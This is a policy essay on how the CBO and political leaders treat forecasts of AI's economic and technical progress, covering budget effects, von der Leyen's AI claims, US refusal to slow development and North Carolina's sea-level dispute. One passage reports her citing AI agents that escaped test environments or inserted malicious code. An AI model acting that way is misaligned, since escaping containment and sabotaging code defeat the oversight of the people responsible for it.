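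CBO attributes the gain to wider adoption of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. In its January report on the next three years, which uses the same forecast, CBO expects adoption to raise productivity in 2027 and 2028. It still projects that economic growth will slow from 2.2% in 2026 to an average of 1.8% a year afterwards, because an ageing population and lower immigration slow the growth of the labour force. Fortune reports that CBO now expects the population to grow by only 0.3% a year, half the rate in its previous outlook, and that the agency calls AI an "offsetting factor".

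Official projections change more slowly than AI forecasts. CBO usually publishes two baselines a year, but published only one in 2025, while the AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months. CBO was still using its February baseline when it answered senators' questions about the outlook in May 2026. METR's November report on Anthropic came eleven months after CBO finished its February forecast.

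Other forecasts of growth and employment are much further from the status quo:

| Source | Growth or output | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036; AI raises output by 1% by 2036 | 4.2% in 2032 |
| Trump administration | 3.0% a year | – |
| Anthropic's economic model, using typical answers from the American public | AI raises GDP by 10% by 2030 | Around 5% in 2030 |
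| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, speaking to Axios in May 2025 | – | Could reach 10–20% within one to five years |

CBO's allowance would raise output by about half a percent by 2030, roughly a twentieth of the figure from Anthropic's model. The administration's 3.0% growth forecast depends on more than AI. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* notes that the administration is "all-in on AI" but doesn't quantify the part of productivity growth that would show AI's contribution. If the administration's forecast held for ten years, the economy would end up about 12% larger than at CBO's 1.8%.

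CBO's central path leaves out a rise in unemployment on the scale that Amodei described, and instead has unemployment falling from 4.6% in 2026. A reader of the baseline can't tell whether the agency thinks mass job loss has a 1% chance or a 15% chance.

### What a tenth of a point is worth

Even a 0.1-point change in annual productivity growth adds up over time. CBO's figures imply a GDP of about $32 trillion in 2026 and $46.7 trillion in 2036. The table below shows roughly the effect of productivity growing 0.1 points more slowly than expected every year from 2027. It assumes steady GDP growth between those years and revenue at 17.7% of GDP, the ten-year average in the House Budget Committee's (2026) summary of the baseline.

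| Year | GDP in the baseline | Lost GDP | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $33.2 trillion | $33 billion | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $38.7 trillion | $193 billion | $34 billion |
| 2036 | $46.7 trillion | $467 billion | $83 billion |
| Ten-year total | – | $2.3 trillion | $410 billion |

The 2024 edition of CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* does this calculation properly. It finds that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower each year would add $304 billion to deficits from 2025 to 2034, including $71 billion in the last year. That is less than the rough figure above because the economy was smaller in that period and because some government spending falls along with revenue. The widely quoted "$300 billion" is therefore correct for the 2024 edition. The 2026 edition covers 2027 to 2036 and finds that four such changes in economic conditions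 would add between $166 billion and $379 billion, which suggests that $300 billion is still about right.

CBO describes these rules of thumb as roughly symmetrical, so its AI allowance should reduce deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. That is a little over 1% of the $24.4 trillion in total deficits projected for 2027 to 2036. The allowance is more significant when compared with the effect of the shrinking workforce. In the 2024 edition, labour force growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower adds $142 billion to deficits, so the AI allowance would offset a slowdown of about 0.2 points.

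CBO designed these rules for small changes, so they may not hold for changes as large as those in the AI forecasts. The administration's growth rate is 1.2 points above CBO's, which at $300 billion per tenth of a point would reduce deficits by $3.6 trillion. But a boom large enough to add a full point to growth would also change interest rates, wages and health spending.

Higher interest rates could cancel much of the benefit. In the 2024 edition, interest rates 0.1 percentage points higher add $324 billion to deficits. If the two rules can be added, faster productivity growth saves nothing once each extra 0.1 points of growth also raises interest rates by nearly 0.1 points. An article in the Washington Examiner argues that interest rates would rise by roughly this much. Its author projects a real interest rate on government debt of 2.53% in 2035 at current productivity growth and 3.04% with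 faster growth. The higher rate and higher health spending produce a deficit of 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%. Interest would account for most of the difference, because with debt about as large as GDP, a rate half a point higher costs about 0.5% of GDP a year once the government has refinanced its debt.

Others expect AI to help the budget, but not by as much as the growth figures suggest. In *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, Bove (2026) reports that economists warn longer lives, a shrinking labour force and an AI arms race could offset some of the savings. An official can accept a forecast of rapid growth from AI and still doubt that it will reduce the debt. To estimate the effect on debt, she needs a separate forecast of how interest rates and spending will respond.

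The administration has argued that AI will let the economy grow without inflation, and that the Federal Reserve can therefore cut interest rates. Newsmax's *CBO Forecasts Higher Deficits Under Trump* (2026), a wire report, points out that CBO's small allowance for AI undercuts that argument.

### The objection that AI has not raised productivity yet

Some economists think even a modest allowance is premature. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. Optimists see the faster growth as an early effect of new technology. Luck argues in a CSIS article that it comes mostly from firms letting go of workers they had "hoarded" in 2020 and 2021, when they kept extra staff because they expected demand to recover.

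If a firm needs 95 workers to meet its orders but employs 100, cutting the extra five raises output per worker by about 5%, even though the firm has adopted no new technology. This gain happens only once, so if firms across the economy have been doing this, productivity growth will fall back when they run out of spare workers.

Luck's first evidence is where the increase came from. Output has grown at about the same pace as before 2020, while labour growth has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year from its usual 3%. The recent pattern looks more like the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because firms employed fewer people.

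Luck also compares industries, because if AI had raised productivity, the industries most exposed to it should have improved most. He tried six measures of exposure, one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries slowed their use of labour after 2022, or where productivity accelerated up to 2024. The amount of labour an industry had hoarded did predict the later slowdown in hours, even when he controlled for each AI measure.

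Another comparison in the article is less convincing. Luck cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. But the San Francisco measure tracks total factor productivity, which excludes gains from giving workers more equipment, so it would normally grow more slowly than labour productivity. It is also volatile, and one year is a short period to judge it by. If the weakness lasted, it would cast doubt on much more of CBO's projection than the AI allowance, because CBO expects total factor productivity to grow by 1.1% a year.

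Staff economists at the Federal Reserve Board reach a similar conclusion about the recent past. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on overall productivity appear small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Effects on jobs also look small and mixed, with some evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers. The clearest effects are on investment in data centres and on prices. Prices have risen enough to push up headline inflation, which counts against expectations that AI will soon lower it.

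Unlike Luck, Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have "large and persistent productivity effects". They reason that AI, like electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies, spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so most of the gains could lie ahead. The paper doesn't estimate how large the gains will be, and it gives its authors' views, not the Federal Reserve's.

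These findings are good evidence against crediting AI with the productivity growth of 2022 to 2024. They are much weaker evidence about 2026 to 2036, the period CBO's allowance covers. Luck's industry data end in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. CBO expects the gain to come from future adoption, so its reasoning holds even if AI has contributed nothing so far.

Luck's estimate of the cost of a mistake seems to apply to a forecaster who expected the productivity boom to continue, but CBO has not projected the recent 2.4% growth into the future. Luck calculates that if the part of the productivity increase that came from reduced labour fully reversed, the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over a decade than forecasters expected. At $300 billion per tenth of a point, that means productivity growth about 0.7 points below the forecast. CBO projects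 growth of 1.8% a year, which, with a population growing by 0.3%, implies that output per person grows by roughly 1.5%. Subtracting 0.7 points leaves 0.8%, well below even the 1.3% of 2013 to 2019. This is only a rough check because the measures differ. If only CBO's AI allowance turned out to be wrong, the cost would be about $300 billion.

CBO has a reasonable answer to critics on both sides. It can tell those who see no effect of AI in the data that 0.1 points is small and depends on adoption already under way. It can tell companies that forecast upheaval that a baseline describes a middle outcome. The second answer is weaker because it explains why CBO leaves upheaval out of its central path but gives Congress no idea how likely upheaval is.

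### What Congress has done with the disagreement

Legislators have so far shown little sign of using the conflict over AI in budget debates. The House Budget Committee did cite a higher growth figure than CBO's in its summary of the February baseline, but this dispute was about the recent past and would have been much the same without AI. CBO had estimated growth of 1.9% in 2025, and the committee noted that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's forecast of 3.7% for the last quarter would bring the year close to 3%. CBO had expected that quarter to be weak because of a government shutdown.

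The Senate held a hearing on the baseline in March. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) contains its replies to written questions from Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren on subjects including federal spending, household saving, tariffs and missile defence.

Legislators can ask forecasters to explain why their forecasts conflict, as Grassley did with CBO. CBO expected the trust fund that pays for Medicare's hospital insurance to run out in 2040, while the fund's trustees expected it to run out in 2033. Grassley asked for every important difference in their assumptions. CBO traced most of the gap to spending per beneficiary, which it projected would grow by 3.5% a year from 2024 to 2034, while the trustees projected 5.1%. CBO's rate is close to the actual rate from 2020 to 2024, and the trustees' is closer to the faster growth of 2000 to 2010. CBO also had eight months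 of newer information, including the effects of a major law.

A senator could request the same kind of comparison on AI by asking CBO and Anthropic what share of work they each expect AI to do by 2030, how much time it will save on that work, and how quickly people who lose their jobs will find new ones. She might learn that they agree on what AI can do but disagree on how fast firms will adopt it, which could be checked against adoption data released every few months.

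Some senators want better data. Luck supports the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan bill that would expand federal data collection on AI and require an annual report on its effects on workers. Better statistics would help CBO revise its allowance, though they would arrive after the changes they measure.

Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, said in an interview carried by Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a larger boost from AI than CBO's 0.1 points, and that he saw no sign that Congress was grappling with the consequences for the budget. A former director's disagreement is a reason not to treat CBO's number as the only credible one.

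### Scenarios without probabilities

In a working paper on fiscal policy and AI, Elmendorf and the economists Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner modelled the federal budget under four scenarios, from broad productivity gains to major and permanent job losses, without saying how likely each one is. For comparison, CBO's baseline has federal debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. Anthropic's economic model has three scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, treats a slowdown in AI progress, continued progress at the current rate and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

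Leaving out the probabilities lets people work on the part of the problem they understand. An economist can estimate what 15% unemployment would do to tax revenue without an opinion on when AGI will arrive. Officials who disagree about AI can still accept her estimate. A treasury can also use it to find weak points, such as an unemployment fund that would run out of money.

But officials can't decide how much to spend on preparing for a scenario without estimating how likely it is. In the earlier example, paying $10,000 to each unemployed person cost $71 billion in the baseline and $255 billion with 15% unemployment, a difference of $184 billion. An official who gives 15% unemployment a 2% chance should add $3.7 billion to the expected cost, while one who gives it a 30% chance should add $55 billion. If the document includes no probability, each official uses her own, so the original disagreement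 remains but nobody has to defend an estimate.

Readers may also mistake a scenario for a forecast, as news outlets did with *AI 2027*. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes an optimistic AI scenario that CBO had published by August 2025. According to the column, the White House economic team believed in that scenario and expected deregulation and AI to bring lower inflation, higher growth and falling debt. Six months later, CBO's baseline included only a tenth of a point of growth from AI.

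The number of scenarios can also mislead. A reader with no other information may treat them all as equally likely. If a finance ministry publishes three scenarios of mass job loss and one of broad gains, she could conclude that mass job loss has a 75% chance, or a 50% chance if the ministry merges the three into one. The views of 10% of Americans matched Anthropic's most extreme scenario, and she could also mistake that share for the probability that the scenario will happen.

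A budget office could keep the advantages of scenarios and avoid some of these problems by using outside forecasters' probabilities. It would publish the cost of each scenario and the probability that each of several named forecasters gives it, including those who expect little change. Legislators would see that preparing for 15% unemployment is worth $3.7 billion on one forecaster's view and $55 billion on another's. The office wouldn't have to endorse either forecast, and it could go on pricing bills against a single baseline. The forecasters would first have to agree on what they were predicting. A budget office is well placed to insist on that because it already measures outcomes, such as unemployment and output, that don't depend on a definition of AGI.

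## Cases of political leaders accepting or rejecting AI forecasts

Political leaders can choose whether to mention a forecast, whereas a budget office has to publish a number even when it is unsure. Leaders usually mention forecasts to support or oppose a decision, so their statements combine a judgment about whether the forecast is right with one about what to do if it is.

### Von der Leyen's claim about human reasoning

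In a speech on the EU's next long-term budget on 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She said the Commission now expected this to happen in 2026.

She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time and allocates 90% of it at the start, and less than 4% is flexible. She cited AI, along with floods, heatwaves and other disasters, as a reason planners need more flexibility. She added that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

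Her argument for flexibility didn't depend on the 2026 date. The next budget runs from 2028 to 2034, so AI that approached human reasoning in 2026 would do so before it began. A forecast of 2032, or a wide range, would have supported her argument at least as well. If the Commission's expectation had moved by 24 years since it negotiated the last budget, a careful listener also had reason to doubt the new date.

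Von der Leyen didn't say who had expected 2050. The year is close to AI researchers' forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and it matches the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast for AGI. Both milestones are much more demanding than "approaching" human reasoning. If the Commission took its old date from such forecasts, much of the 24-year change came from switching to an easier milestone.

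### The basis for the claim

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, and named four experts: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal.

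Three of the four people the Commission cited run companies that benefit when people expect a lot from AI. Their statements are also not fully independent of one another, because Nvidia's sales depend on AI companies' spending. The Commission had better reason to cite Bengio, who has no AI product to sell, but his published forecast was later than von der Leyen's. In 2023 he estimated that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. Von der Leyen's "next year" was at the early end even of Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027, although she was describing less capable AI than either man was.

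The disclosure led to a second complaint, this time to the European Ombudsman. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT. The Commission replied that its staff use AI in their daily work, always with human oversight. The link raises the question of whether officials collected the sources before the speech or searched for them after the ICCL asked. It doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the answer, since an official could have used ChatGPT only to find a page.

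### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. It had 73 signatories from Europe, Britain and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number at more than 200. Kris Shrishak, who works for the ICCL, had signed the letter.

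The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter's main paragraphs. The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and warned that repeating them damaged the Commission's credibility and fed a speculative bubble. They also asked von der Leyen to check such claims in future and seek impartial scientific evidence.

According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026. The spokesperson said it was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that plans should allow for different scenarios.

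This reply is consistent with the speech if "approach" means something well short of "reach". But the spokesperson dropped the date, the most striking part of the claim, without saying von der Leyen had been wrong to give it. A claim without the date would have been easy to defend in May.

By then, journalists had also overstated the claim. MLex summarized it as AI reaching "human-level reasoning". Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, describes a statement about AI that would surpass people, which von der Leyen had not mentioned in the speech. Someone who read only the news reports could have rejected a forecast she never made.

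### Was she right about 2026?

Von der Leyen never defined "approach human reasoning", so the answer depends on what she meant.

| Possible meaning | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI reasons better than it used to | True, but also true in earlier years |
| AI matches skilled people on many hard problems with answers that others can check | Largely true in mathematics and programming |
| AI matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work | Disputed, and most experts expect it much later |

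Under the first meaning, the claim was almost certain to be true. Good evidence supports the second. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. By May 2026, METR had found that one model succeeded four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The third meaning is close to the definition of AGI for which the expert panel's median forecast was 2050. Even the AI Futures Project, which expects fast progress, forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027.

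The letter should be judged by the same standard. Its signatories were right that von der Leyen had presented a contested forecast as the Commission's expectation, with no definition or source. She could have mentioned contrary evidence. Two months before the speech, Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, described a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey question was about one method, so a researcher who expected a new method to succeed by 2030 could have given the same answer. The question was also about AGI, not the weaker milestone in the speech.

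The letter's argument about motives is less convincing. A financial interest is a good reason to give a forecast less weight, but it doesn't make the forecast false. The signatories named the three executives but left out Bengio, whose presence on the list weakens the charge that the Commission only repeated marketing. They also criticised claims about "superintelligence" and "AGI", terms that don't appear in the speech. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, they stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. The Olympiad results, by then four months old, were some evidence for a narrow version of that prediction, though they revealed little about reasoning outside mathematics.

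It is also hard to show that the forecast cost Europe anything. Shrishak and Birhane cite the Commission's own text-generating tool, which costs about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million paid to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. The cloud payments came before the speech. The tool could be worth the money or not, whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or in 2050. Their better example is the AI Continent plan of April 2025, in which the Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. An official document thus contains the same kind of assumption, which shows that the speech was not an isolated slip.

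### A second appeal to company leaders

Sixteen months after the budget speech, von der Leyen again cited the heads of AI companies, this time to support slowing down. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, she said they had told the EU it was time to "pace the frontier". She didn't name them. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her reasoning: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

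The 2025 objection applies less well here. Executives who ask for slower development seem to be speaking against their own interest, which would make their warning more informative, though a coordinated slowdown could also protect the leading companies from newer rivals. This time von der Leyen also cited incidents, which outsiders can investigate in a way they can't investigate an executive's expectations. She mentioned AI agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code, and the attack on Hugging Face in July.

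She announced that she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts, but gave no date. She also promised to work with Canada and Britain on model testing and early warnings. The Commission had already set up a team of 38 officials to deal with AI risks, as McNeil (2026) reported in July in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. These steps are modest given that she had just warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible".

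Supporting a slowdown also fitted von der Leyen's industrial policy. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) notes that she said Europe need not develop the leading models to gain the most from them. Under that strategy, a pause in frontier development would hurt Europe less than it would hurt a country whose companies lead the field.

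### Washington's refusal to slow down

American officials were already hearing forecasts of imminent powerful AI before the administration changed in January 2025. Salvaggio describes a conversation about AGI between Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, and the journalist Ezra Klein. They first defined AGI as AI that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" and later as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. A successor would have had to choose one of these definitions before checking whether Buchanan had been right.

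Some officials in the new administration rejected the forecasts outright. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. He argued that if they were right, the leading model should have improved itself and moved ahead of the others, but that several companies' models were performing about equally well.

The administration's policy was more mixed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, called for faster construction of data centres and fewer regulations, but also for government testing of advanced models for national security risks. In June 2026, US authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic and its partners had said that one of the models, Mythos, could find unknown security weaknesses by itself and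 chain them together. The block shows that the government was willing to restrict an AI company, but not that it accepted any forecast about later models, because it was responding to an ability that a model reportedly already had.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories, including Amodei, asked the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Officials could have agreed without accepting any particular forecast of when AI would become dangerous, because the signatories weren't asking for a slowdown yet.

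Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed a petition in October 2025 to ban the development of superintelligence, also issued a warning in September.

Trump rejected new guardrails within two days of the essay, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). Soares and Jahangir report that US officials and some technology executives were arguing that a slowdown could give China an advantage.

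A president can believe the warnings about AI and still refuse to pause because China would continue. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if American companies continue at full speed, 9% if they pause alone, and 4% if China pauses too. If he considers a pause worthwhile only when it lowers the risk by at least three percentage points, he should refuse to pause alone but agree to a joint pause. A president with the same threshold who puts the risk at 1% should refuse both, because no pause could lower it by more than one point.

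Both presidents would give Amodei the same answer. To tell them apart, someone would have to offer a joint pause that each country could verify. Trump's refusal in September is therefore much stronger evidence of his policy than of what he thinks AI will do.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord doesn't commit anyone to slowing AI development. It does more than nothing but less than Amodei's first proposal, which also involved outside scrutiny. An official could support it because she expects dangerous AI soon, or because she doesn't and wants a less burdensome alternative to regulation.

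A few days later, Trump put a senior official, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New "Super Intelligence" Czar* (2026). A government can make such an appointment to speed up AI development as easily as to control it.

The forecasts of November 2026 provide a better test. Sacks argued in 2025 that AI was not yet speeding up its own development in the way forecasters had predicted, and METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research bears directly on that argument. An official who had opposed a slowdown for Sacks's reason should at least reconsider, but one who had opposed it because of China need not, and might even conclude that the race had become more urgent.

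### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario published the month before. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Vance didn't endorse the dates or the ending of *AI 2027*, though some campaigners have treated the fact that he read it as a sign of its influence. In the same interview he played down fears of mass unemployment, citing bank tellers, who kept their jobs after banks installed cash machines. He seems to have taken the danger of an AI race with China seriously but doubted that AI would replace workers as quickly as the scenario predicts.

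Others in the administration used the authors' revised forecasts to dismiss *AI 2027*. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, said in November 2025 that he now expected AGI around 2030, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan argued on X that the scenario's title had been misleading. In January 2026 The Guardian reported the later dates under the headline *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

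Krishnan had a point about the title. Readers will probably take a year in a title as the forecast, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. The title also made the revision look like a delay of three years, when his median had moved by about two.

A forecaster who moves to a later date may still consider the earlier one possible. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but he still gave a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, so an official who reads "delayed until 2030" can't rule out an earlier arrival.

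A forecaster who uses evidence well will often change her dates, but she shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will move in. If she expected her median to move from 2028 to 2030 over the next year, she should move it now. A long run of delays would therefore be a good reason to suspect that a forecaster tends to give dates that are too early. A single delay is weak evidence of that, and in November 2026 Kokotajlo's group reversed direction and moved its dates earlier.

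The group's new forecast of 2027 was for a superhuman AI researcher, not for AGI, so it doesn't show that the scenario was right, though it weakens the claim that the 2025 delay refuted it. Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that revising a forecast harms trust less than being wrong does, but nobody in those experiments had a political reason to publicize the revision.

### North Carolina's sea-level projection

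A similar dispute occurred earlier over sea level, where the evidence was better and the politics more local. In 2010 a panel of scientists advising North Carolina's Coastal Resources Commission, which regulates building on the coast, projected that the sea would rise 15 to 55 inches by 2100. The panel recommended planning for 39 inches.

Local groups campaigned against using the figure because they worried about its effect on property values and development. They preferred to extend past tide measurements in a straight line, which gives a rise of about eight inches in a century at Wilmington. The lowest value in the panel's range, 15 inches, was nearly twice that, so arguing about the panel's precision could not have reconciled the two forecasts.

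The disagreement was about whether the rise would accelerate. Straight-line extrapolation assumes a constant rate, while the panel expected warming to speed up the rise. An early draft of a bill in the state legislature would have required officials to extend historical data only in a straight line. That would have settled a scientific question by law, because no official forecast could have included acceleration, whatever the evidence.

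The law the legislature passed in 2012 was milder. It barred the commission from adopting a rate of sea-level rise for regulation before July 2016, left counties and towns free to adopt their own, and asked the panel for an updated report. Although critics often describe the law as a ban on climate science, a legislator could have believed the projection and still voted for the delay if she thought it was too early to restrict building because of a rise that would take 90 years. Support for the early draft is harder to explain that way.

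The commission then told the panel to look only 30 years ahead. The new report, published in 2015, gave separate ranges for different parts of the coast, together spanning about 2 to 11 inches of sea-level rise by 2045. The smaller numbers caused much less dispute. They were consistent with the earlier ones, because an accelerating rise does most of its damage in the later decades. The shorter horizon matched a typical mortgage but left out the period the panel had been most worried about.

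Some researchers blame the original reaction on excessive precision, since 39 inches is an exact figure for a date so far away. The single planning number probably was easier to attack than the range. But the people who objected would have faced restrictions under any value in that range, and another forecast was available that would have cost them less. Participants in the sea-level experiments, by contrast, had no property at stake.

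AI forecasters can't copy the solution directly. Tide gauges measure sea level every day, so everyone could agree on what had happened so far while disagreeing about acceleration. AI forecasters disagree about how to measure present progress as well as about the future. A shorter horizon would let people check the forecast sooner, but it would also leave out any danger that experts expect later.

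### Comparing the leaders' responses

| Response | Who supplied the forecast | Fit with existing plans | Cost of acting on it | Openness about the basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen accepts an early date, 2025 | Three company heads and a professor, by the Commission's account | Supported the flexible budget she wanted | Low | Named sources only after a formal request |
| Von der Leyen accepts a warning, 2026 | Heads of AI companies | Supported EU regulation and a focus on using AI | Low for the steps she announced | Cited incidents but didn't name the executives |
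| Trump refuses to slow down, 2026 | Company heads, their staff and academics | Conflicted with the aim of winning a race | High | Officials cited China, but gave no estimate of the risk |
| White House adviser dismisses *AI 2027*, 2025 | A forecasting group with no AI model to sell | Conflicted with the same aim | High | Pointed to a revision that its author had made public |
| North Carolina delays using a projection, 2012 | A state panel of scientists | Conflicted with coastal development | High for property owners | The panel's report and range were public |

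Leaders accepted forecasts that suited their plans and resisted those that didn't. The source of the forecast seems to have mattered less. Trump resisted a warning from company heads that von der Leyen accepted the same week, and North Carolina's legislators resisted scientists who had no commercial interest.

These five responses can't establish that politicians believe whatever is convenient. In all of them, the forecasts that suited a leader's plans were easy to act on, and the unwelcome ones were hard to act on. A leader who judged every forecast fairly and then considered how hard it would be to act would have responded the same way. Separating the two explanations would require cases where a leader heard a welcome forecast that was hard to act on, or an unwelcome one that was easy to act on.

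These cases also became well known because somebody objected. Suppose 100 leaders hear an unwelcome forecast, and 50 quietly adjust their plans while 50 reject it in public. If journalists report 10% of the adjustments and 80% of the rejections, a researcher who collects the reports will find 5 acceptances and 40 rejections, and will conclude that leaders reject unwelcome forecasts 89% of the time instead of 50%.

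Stated reasons don't solve the problem, because leaders choose them for an audience. Trump's officials may sincerely fear China, or may think that argument will persuade more people than saying they don't believe the warnings. The four experts the Commission listed may be ones von der Leyen's staff had read before she spoke, or ones they found several months later when the ICCL asked. Both leaders could also have had several reasons and mentioned only one.

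Documents written before the decision would be much better evidence. An early draft of the budget speech that cited a source would show where "next year" came from, and a White House memo estimating the risk would show whether officials rejected Amodei's forecast or only his proposal. Without such records, the best available check is whether officials treat forecasts consistently. If the Commission demands independent evidence for a forecast that AI will stall, it should have demanded the same for the forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in a year.
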